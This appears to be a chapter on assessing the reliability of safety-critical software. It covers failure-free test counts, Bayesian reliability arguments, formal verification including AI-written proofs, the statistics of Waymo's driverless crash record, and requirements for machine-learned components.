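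### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose a program fails on each demand with probability p, whatever happened on earlier demands. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is no worse than p, the tester needs enough tests that a program exactly at p would pass them all with a probability of only 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

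n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95 percent confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The tester therefore needs about 3/p tests, or about 4.6/p at 99 percent confidence. For software that runs continuously, the same rule gives the number of test hours instead of the number of tests.

| Claim | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
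| 10⁻³ per demand | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ per demand | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3.0 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to accumulate three billion hours.

The reactor's shutdown software needs 29,956 tests. Real demands arise about once in ten years, so waiting for that many would take 300,000 years. Engineers can instead feed the program simulated pressure readings. If each simulated demand takes a minute, one test rig can finish in three weeks. Without the relief valve, the whole shutdown would need a PFD of 10⁻⁵. Allotting the software a tenth of that probability would require three million tests, or nearly six years on the same rig.

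Good software can also fail such a test. A program that fails on one demand in 100,000 is ten times better than the plant requires, but it has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 29,956 tests.

### What one failure does to the claim

Suppose the shutdown program fails once during the 29,956 tests. The probability of seeing no more than one failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With p at 10⁻⁴, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.15, for a total of 0.20, so confidence in the 10⁻⁴ claim falls from 95 to 80 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the engineers could claim only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

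A tester who had decided beforehand to allow one failure would have needed about 47,400 tests. Extending the test to that number only after seeing a failure is not quite legitimate, because a program whose failure probability is exactly 10⁻⁴ would then have two chances to pass. Its probability of acceptance would rise from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

Engineers will want to correct the fault, and the corrected program needs a new count. Daniels and Tudor point out that 10,000 hours without a failure are much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures, each followed by a correction. Both programs finish with no known faults, but more faults will probably appear in the second. A correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction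 can make a program.

### When the test count is valid

Each kind of demand must be as common in the tests as in real use. Suppose the pressure rises very fast in a fifth of the reactor's overpressures, and the program misses one in 100 of those. Its true PFD is 0.2 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻³, which is 20 times the target. A tester who simulated only slow rises could run 30 million tests without seeing a failure.

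The tests must also be independent, so engineers reset the program's memory after every demand. The program may still need memory within a demand, for instance to work out how fast the pressure is rising. Ladkin therefore treats the whole sequence of readings from one reset to the next as a single input.

Testers need an oracle, a reliable way to recognise wrong outputs. Ashmore used an executable specification as the oracle for a control algorithm already in service. The algorithm alone could process about a million cases a second on each processor core, but checking the answers cut the rate to 320. Even at that rate, Ashmore estimated that a 32-core computer could test every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three on/off signals within a day, so a program that small does not need a statistical argument.

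If an oracle misses half of all failures, a clean test supports a claim only half as strong. If the oracle's author misread a requirement the same way the programmer did, no amount of testing will reveal the mistake.

A test result applies only to the tested version on equivalent hardware. After a change, engineers need new tests or an argument that the old results still apply.

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear station shows that this kind of testing is practical. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that statistical testing supported the claimed PFD of 10⁻³ with high confidence. That result came only after regulators had licensed the station on other evidence, including extensive static analysis, which examines code without running it.

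### Why testing cannot confirm one in a billion

Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long, on average, a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would have to be tested before it first failed. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once, which they considered the usual economic limit, would take 114,000 years, and even testing 10,000 would take 114 years. A single failure would also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

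Faster tests help most with systems that receive inputs infrequently in real use. If a system receives one input an hour and a test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 32 years. At one input a day, the wait falls to about 16 months. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so Butler and Finelli saw little to gain from faster tests for such software.

Faster computers have since weakened that part of their argument. Three billion hours at ten inputs a second is about 10¹⁴ inputs. If flight control software ran as fast as Ashmore's small algorithm, 10,000 cores could check that many in about a year. But the simulated flights would have to include every rare combination of weather, sensor faults and crew actions at its true frequency. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that as it becomes practical to run more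 tests, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle come to matter more than the number of tests. A one-in-a-billion claim needs a simulation that is almost never wrong, which is hard to test.

### Extrapolating from bug fixes

Because testers usually correct the faults they find, a program should become more reliable during testing. Reliability growth models project this improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each correction divides the probability by about four.

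On that curve, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input that a ten-hour flight requires. The 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the experiment's six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume the curve continues far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing each one improves reliability less.

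### How much prior belief can add

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. They may know that a careful team wrote it or that similar programs have worked well. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as test results arrive. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to see whether reasonable prior beliefs could make up for the missing hours of testing.

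They began with an assessor who has no prior opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, this assessor should expect the software to survive another t hours with probability:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure, and an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing.

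Prior belief adds two parameters, a and b, and the probability becomes:

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

If a is 1, the prior belief counts as b extra hours of failure-free running. If an assessor wants to claim an even chance that the software will survive a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000, b must be 999,000. The assessor must therefore have believed almost the entire claim before the test began.

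A good development record cannot justify such a strong belief. If a company's last n systems all met their targets, an assessor with no other information should give the next one a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) of meeting its target. After ten successes, the probability is 11/12, leaving a 1 in 12 chance that the next system will miss its target. Companies also seldom have data showing that their earlier systems met targets as strict as 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but they expect no dramatic improvement.

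The level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. A few lines of code in a protection system, for example, are much easier to assess than an air traffic control network. Engineers often cite Littlewood and Strigini's work for a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but in 2011 the two denied having set one.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

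An expert may be 99 percent sure that a program meets some target but have no idea how to describe the remaining doubt. Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for this situation. The expert states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst prior consistent with them. Their example works as follows:

1. An expert is 99 percent confident that the software's PFD is no more than 5 × 10⁻⁴.
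2. In the worst case, the PFD is exactly 5 × 10⁻⁴ with 99 percent probability, and with 1 percent probability the software always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495.
3. The software then handles 50 demands without failing, which rules out software that always fails. The most damaging possibility left for the 1 percent is a PFD of about one in 50, because such software is bad but still has a 36 percent chance of passing.
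4. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is now 0.000573.

Fifty tests have reduced the figure by a factor of 18. Further tests would bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the expert did not say how likely better values are. If the expert also gives some probability that the program has no faults, this limit disappears, and enough failure-free demands can support any target.

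The same method could help with the reactor. An expert who is 90 percent confident that the shutdown program's PFD is no more than 5 × 10⁻⁵ could use 10⁻⁴ in the plant's calculations after about 800 failure-free tests. An expert who is 50 percent confident would need about 5,600. Both figures are far below 29,956, but the tests would support a weaker claim, an average chance of failure on the next demand instead of 95 percent confidence in a limit. That claim also depends on the expert having good grounds for the initial confidence.

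### When the tests may not be independent

If several tests are nearly identical, each one adds little evidence. Thirty thousand tests made up of 3,000 different demands, each repeated ten times, provide about as much evidence as 3,000 tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to assessors who are unsure whether their tests are independent. In their model, a failure on one test can make failure on the next more or less likely. At the extreme, every test has the same outcome, so 30,000 successes provide no more evidence than one. They conclude that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic.

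Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a long run of successful tests can reduce confidence in the software. They consider an assessor who is 75 percent confident that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 10⁻⁵ or better, wants to claim 10⁻⁴ or better, and has some doubt that the tests are independent. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence in the claim first rises and then falls. After millions of successes, even software with a PFD of 10⁻⁵ should have failed at least once, so the assessor has more reason to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures.

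This reversal does not happen if the assessor believes the software may be free of faults, since perfect software would also never fail. Suppose an assessor gives 70 percent probability to perfection and 10 percent to tests whose outcomes tend to repeat. Confidence in the 10⁻⁴ claim then levels off at about 87.5 percent, however long the testing lasts. To raise it further, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a trial in which the oracle must detect deliberately planted faults.

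In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure, which is often what an operator most wants to know.

### "Proven in use"

A supplier may argue that software needs no further testing because it has already run for millions of hours. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe a typical case in which a client wants to run a continuous SIL 3 function on an existing operating system and has logs of about 10⁸ hours in which that function never failed. Whether the logs are long enough depends on which end of the SIL 3 band is used. SIL 3 requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so 3 × 10⁷ hours would seem to be enough, and the client has more than that. The table in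 IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce uses the strict end of the band and requires 3 × 10⁸ hours, which is more than the client has.

The main problem is showing that past use represents future use, not the number of hours. An operating system keeps state from earlier events, so a single trial is everything that happens between start-up and shutdown, and few such sessions repeat exactly. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how a client could show that future inputs will match past ones. They may be too strict, because sampling requires only that old and new sessions come from the same distribution. But even that is hard to show when the client plans to use the software for something new.

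Small differences in use can matter a great deal. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, the problem will not appear in the old operating record. In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but the program soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

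Failure records are often incomplete too. If users report only one failure in ten, 10⁸ hours without a report support a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which does not meet SIL 3. If the supplier issued corrections during those hours, much of the record also comes from older versions.

### The dispute over statistical evaluation

Daniels and Tudor argue that suppliers are pressing regulators to accept commercial and open-source software based on its service history. They fear that simple statistical models will make such claims look stronger than they are. Ladkin agrees that nobody should look up a number in IEC 61508 and apply it without further work.

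In their 2022 reply, Littlewood and Strigini separate three complaints that they think Daniels and Tudor mix together. The complaints are that engineers sometimes misuse a method, that a model sometimes does not fit the system, and that there is sometimes too little evidence. They think misuse is no reason to give up a method, and that lack of evidence rules it out only for the strictest targets.

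They also object that the alternative, Daniels and Tudor's appeal to aviation's safety record, is itself a statistical argument. To complete it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems developed to the aviation standard achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the standard was the reason. They could then estimate how likely the next aircraft is to achieve 10⁻⁹.

Littlewood and Strigini are more convincing on protective functions with targets around 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, where a few weeks of realistic tests can provide direct evidence. Daniels and Tudor's warning applies best to large programs that retain state for a long time, especially when a supplier reports only the total number of hours. Neither side claims that testing can confirm 10⁻⁹ in advance.

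In the mailing-list exchange *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, Jones (2025) challenged another engineer's statement that the 1993 paper rules out statistical evaluation for SIL 2 and above. That statement is too broad, since 2,995 tests can support a PFD of 10⁻³, the strict end of SIL 2 for functions that act on demand.

### What formal verification establishes

Testing covers a sample of a program's behaviour, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover all the behaviour that a model of the program describes.

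Static analysis is the most automatic form of proof. Some tools only look for suspicious patterns, but a sound analyser can show that no input will cause a particular kind of error, such as dividing by zero or overflowing a counter. It does this by estimating the range of values each variable can take. These estimates can be wider than the true range, so the tool also raises false alarms that engineers have to investigate.

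A model checker explores every state that a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. For the blade machine, the rule would be that the program always stops the blade when either cover switch reads open. The decision depends on two switches and a button, which have only eight combinations, so the checker would quickly find that the blade keeps running when the cover is open and the start button is held. Each extra bit of memory can double the number of states, so engineers often have to check a simplified model of a large program.

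In theorem proving, a person or program writes a proof that the code meets its specification for every possible input, and a computer checks each step. This can cover programs with too many states to explore one by one. It has also been slow and expensive, partly because each loop needs an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass, and a useful one can be hard to find.

Formal methods are already in everyday use. Daniels and Tudor describe a Microsoft tool that checks Windows device drivers and has greatly reduced system crashes. They also report a 2018 trial at Warwick University on automotive software with 48 planted errors. Human reviewers and two software tools, one of them formal, each found all 48. The formal tool was 60 to 80 percent faster and found one error that nobody had planted. Because Tudor's company makes that tool and the other methods matched it on the planted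 errors, the trial is better evidence that the tool saves time than that it makes software safer.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, so a proof of Boeing's MCAS would have succeeded even though the specification was unsafe. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. A proof that the reactor's shutdown program reacts to every high-pressure reading does not help if residue blocks the pipe to the sensor. If the proof covers only the source code, the compiler could still introduce a fault, and damaged hardware could run correct code wrongly.

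A proof can also be wrong. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to greatly reduce this problem, but saw no similar remedy for the gap between a mathematical model and the real world. A bridge designer can allow for that gap by making the bridge stronger than the model requires, but software has no clear equivalent. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

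For these reasons, a proof does not give a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini treat it as evidence that a program may be perfect. CBI can use this kind of belief, and a designer needs it when pairing a complex protection channel with a very simple one. An engineer who has proved the shutdown program correct should still run the 29,956 tests, because realistic tests on the real hardware can expose some mistakes that a proof misses.

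### Proofs written by AI

Language models are removing much of the labour from theorem proving. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 write proofs for Coq, a program that checks proofs. The agent proved every lemma they set without help from a Coq expert, including all 318 in one library, where earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight. Engineers do not have to trust the model's reasoning, because Coq rejects any proof with an invalid step.

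Proof can also find faults that ordinary tests miss. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for 500 real software issues and used them to check corrections written by Claude Opus 4.8. A quarter of the corrections that passed the usual tests were wrong for at least one input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85 to 95 percent, while a structured specification in ordinary language did not solve the problem. The programs were not safety-critical, and the proofs take the behaviour of some existing functions as given.

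The specification is now the weaker point. *P³* (2026) describes the danger as misplaced trust, because a checker will accept a useless program if the specification demands too little. Suppose the blade machine's specification says only that the blade must stop when the cover is open and nobody is holding the start button. The faulty program would meet it. *P³* describes a partial defence: alter a correct program and see whether the specification rejects the altered versions. Adding the start-button condition to a correct program would expose this gap, provided a person or tool tried that change.

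Language models have also begun to write specifications. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step method in which Claude Code writes the specification, the program and the proof, and the Dafny tool checks that they agree. If the model gets the machine's requirements wrong, all three can contain the same mistake and still pass. Someone who understands the hazard therefore needs to read the specification, even if nobody reads the proof.

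## Judging a driverless fleet by its record

Nobody has written a complete specification of good driving, so a proof that software meets its specification does not show that a driverless car is safe enough. Much of the best evidence comes from counting crashes on public roads, but for years driverless cars had driven too few miles for the counts to mean much. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to compare their rate of serious-injury crashes with that of human drivers, but not enough to compare death rates.

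### Why one estimate was 275 million miles and another five billion

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. The US road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the usual rule for failure-free tests, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it matches that rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives RAND's figure for showing a 20 percent improvement as 4.97 billion miles.

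The first test is short because it allows no deaths. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, and would have a 5 percent chance of causing none. But a fleet that was 20 percent safer would still cause 2.4 on average, so it would have only a 9 percent chance of passing. Such a fleet needs a longer test that allows some deaths and compares the total with the human one:

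1. Over 4.97 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths.
2. A fleet 20 percent safer would cause about 43.
3. A count that averages 43 typically varies by about √43, or 6.6.
4. For 95 percent confidence, the gap must be 1.645 times that, or about 11, which is exactly the difference between 54 and 43.

Even then, the fleet would have only a 50 percent chance of passing, and it would need about 11 billion miles to raise that chance to 80 percent. A larger improvement would take far fewer miles to detect.

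### What prior belief changes

RAND's method ignores everything engineers know about the cars before they reach the road. Zhao and colleagues included it by using conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst prior consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10 percent of the probability lies just above the human death rate, where bad cars are hardest to tell from good ones. After n miles without a death, the odds that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers are:

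(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) × n)

Reaching 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts only 10 percent confident needs 476 million miles.

The saving comes entirely from the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on a simple backup system that can stop the car safely. The backup would use no machine learning, and engineers could verify it by conventional methods. That might justify some confidence, but 90 percent confidence in a hundredfold improvement would be hard to justify this way, because the backup also has to recognise when to stop.

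Deaths sharply increase the mileage required. If the cars had caused 43 deaths, the same assessor would need 79 billion miles to claim a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, because 43 deaths would be strong evidence against the assessor's initial expectation of almost none.

Companies also record how often a human supervisor takes over from the software, and these events are common enough to count easily. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns against using them to measure safety, partly because this would reward a company for reducing takeovers rather than danger.

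### Three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes the percentage reductions in crashes and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply the counts below. The confidence intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
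|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's previous release, *From the road* (2026), covered 220 million miles through March and reported a 94 percent reduction in serious crashes. Its figures implied three such crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers. The latest count could still rise, because Waymo classes a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report.

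The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which can happen even to a car that drives perfectly.

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault and crashes with mechanical causes. The newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from part of 2025. The one that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. The figures therefore measure the safety of the whole service in traffic, not the failure rate of the software.

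### Building the human benchmark

The human figures are estimates, and Waymo builds them in four steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, leave out freeways, and divide by the miles that people drove there.
2. Count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing that with 1.9 would make its record look almost twice as bad.
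3. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes.
4. For injuries of any severity, allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.

The fourth step raises the estimated injury-crash rate for human drivers by 47 percent. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons do not include it, so they probably understate how often human drivers have those crashes.

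One difference in how serious crashes are counted favours Waymo. Its count includes only crashes that the company reported to the federal government as serious or fatal and that the police also rated that way, whereas the human count includes every crash that the police rated as serious. If Waymo reported an injury as moderate and the police rated it as serious, the crash would be missing from Waymo's count. That count is only three, so a few omissions would matter, but adding ten crashes would still leave a reduction of 78 percent.

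### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident from 2021 to 2024 and, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

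By that standard, only 22 percent of 736 crashes were worth reporting. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data.

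For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81 percent reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The result for San Francisco was weaker, perhaps partly because the researchers did not adjust for location. They used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive.

The institute judged the crashes itself, but it had to rely on mileage from Waymo and on descriptions that the operating companies wrote. It could not calculate crash rates for any other company, because none publishes enough mileage data and the law does not require it. Teoh and colleagues also consider their method unsustainable as fleets grow, since people have to read every description.

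### Why deaths support much weaker conclusions

The US traffic death rate was about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 serious crashes. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Even if no crash involving a Waymo car had killed anyone, cars no safer than human drivers would have a 4 percent chance of matching that record. If there had been one death, the chance of their doing at least as well would be 16 percent.

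Waymo includes deaths in its serious category but does not report them separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It counted three serious crashes, so at most three were fatal. Three deaths would be about what the national rate predicts, so the record could be consistent with no reduction in deaths, even though it strongly supports a reduction in serious injuries.

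Waymo also has indirect evidence from reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This makes a lower death rate more plausible, but the result depends on how well the simulation represents Waymo's cars and other people's reactions.

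Direct evidence may not require billions of miles. RAND's figure of five billion applies to a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers. If Waymo's cars reached 525 million miles with no more than two deaths, the company could claim with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was below 1.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet 80 percent safer than human drivers would have an 87 percent chance of meeting that standard. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 525 million miles in autumn 2027.

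### Could the comparison be unfair?

The serious-injury result could be due to chance only if Waymo had overstated the human crash rate more than sixfold. None of the usual objections seems to account for an error that large, although several limit where the result applies.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the five cities gets much snow. A good record in these cities is therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive on freeways or in snow. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this could bias the comparison against Waymo if its cars drive more at night than other vehicles do.

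The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. But if sober, attentive drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had 29 over the same distance, and Waymo's three would still be 90 percent fewer. Comparing Waymo only with newer cars makes little difference, according to a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re led with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

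Empty cars are a more serious problem, because Waymo's cars often drive to their next passenger with nobody inside, so a crash has fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the more severe crashes of all American driverless operators with those of human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the figure was 44 percent, which closed about 42 percent of the gap.

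Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the improvement. Still, some of the reduction in injuries comes from carrying fewer people rather than from better driving. The airbag figures are therefore more useful than the injury figures to a passenger deciding whether to ride in a Waymo.

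Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers, so other researchers can check how it classified them. They have no similar way to check its mileage. Legally requiring companies to report mileage would help, and would also open those that now publish nothing to scrutiny.

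### An old record for new software

Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, some no longer in use. If a new version ran for a month, or about 17 million miles, and caused serious crashes as often as human drivers do, it would have three or four. Adding those to the existing three would still leave the overall reduction at about 89 percent, so the problem would be hard to detect from the headline figure.

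Waymo answers that splitting the miles by version would leave too few miles in each group, and that studies of emergency braking systems also combine different products. Waymo assesses each new version separately before release. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring how driverless cars have affected road safety so far, but much less useful for deciding whether to release the next version.

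Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old software version's record can count towards a new version. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the 95 percent target. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99 percent confident needs another 19 million, and one who is 80 percent confident needs another 170 million. At Waymo's pace, 19 million miles would take about five weeks and 170 million about ten months, by which time the company would probably have changed the software again. The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city.

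### Mistakes that every car can make

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle. A Waymo car misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which Waymo then recalled. For a driverless fleet, a recall means installing a corrected version.

A shared fault can also be dangerous for a long time without affecting the crash figures. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Some incidents came after an update meant to prevent them, and Waymo issued a recall that December. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents added nothing to the injury count. If one such pass in a thousand hit a child, there would be a 98 percent chance that 19 passes injured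 nobody.

Waymo's injury totals include any harm such faults have caused, and one update can correct every car, whereas nobody can retrain every careless driver overnight. But the totals reflect past conditions, and the risk could rise quickly if Waymo expanded into many more school districts or if a change in road layout triggered a hidden fault across a city. Regulators therefore need to count dangerous behaviour as well as injuries.

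They also need to investigate individual crashes, because a crash rate doesn't show what caused the crashes. Teoh and colleagues mention that the NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Single crashes have also ended entire programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

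### When the log omits the type of failure

Many driverless cars have a monitor that can overrule the main software and brake. The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when a log records that the monitor failed but not in which way.

In one example, the assessor begins 90 percent confident that the monitor makes no more than about one mistake in nine billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one mistake. Restoring 95 percent confidence in the original claim takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the log does not give the type of mistake, and about 10 trillion if it does.

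Knowing the type of mistake makes the requirement stricter because it gives a sceptic a stronger argument. If the monitor failed to brake, the sceptic can argue that a good monitor of this kind would err almost entirely by braking too often, so even one missed danger suggests that this monitor is bad. An assessor who does not know the type cannot make that argument, so their worst-case calculation is too optimistic. If the assessor cannot rule out that good monitors never make one type of mistake, no amount of further success restores the lost confidence.

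The missing detail makes no difference if there have been no failures. If there have been some, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible mix of types and using the lowest confidence. Their figures concern a monitor's decisions and do not translate directly into miles or injuries. Salako and Muhammad also assume that engineers can correctly identify each mistake. That is difficult when the monitor brakes, because engineers have to reconstruct in simulation what would have happened if it had not.

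Federal crash reports have gaps too. Jang found that operators' written accounts left out the airbag deployment in at least 20 of the 112 crashes that had one. In another 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other party. A language model that read only the operators' accounts identified seven of those 26.

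## Setting requirements for machine-learned components

Engineers must set requirements for the software in driverless cars before the cars carry anyone, and so before crash records can show how safe the fleet has been. Much of that software consists of neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that uses thousands to billions of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so several methods that work for ordinary software don't work for neural networks.

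### What changes when behaviour is learned from data

Suppose the maker of the blade machine replaces the cover switches with a camera and trains a network to stop the blade whenever a hand comes near it. The old requirement was simply to stop the blade when the cover had risen 5 mm. Nobody can write an equally complete description of every image that shows a hand, which may be gloved, wet or half hidden. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, explains that the training data take the place of a specification. A reviewer therefore has no individual requirements to trace to parts of the network.

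It is also hard to correct one weakness without affecting the network's other behaviour. If the network often misses gloved hands, the maker can add pictures of gloved hands and retrain it, but retraining changes weights throughout the network and may make it worse at recognising bare hands. In ordinary software, engineers usually design safeguards so that they can test each one separately.

Code coverage is of little use in testing a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that a single test can reach 100 percent coverage, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Coverage testing exposed the start-button fault in the old program because that fault was a separate condition in the code, whereas a network's tendency to miss gloves is spread over many weights.

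A neural network can fail even when its code has no faults, for example by not detecting a hand in an image. Sometimes the cause is a gap or a wrong label in the training data, but some errors usually remain even when the data are good. As with other software, these errors aren't random, because the same image normally gives the same answer.

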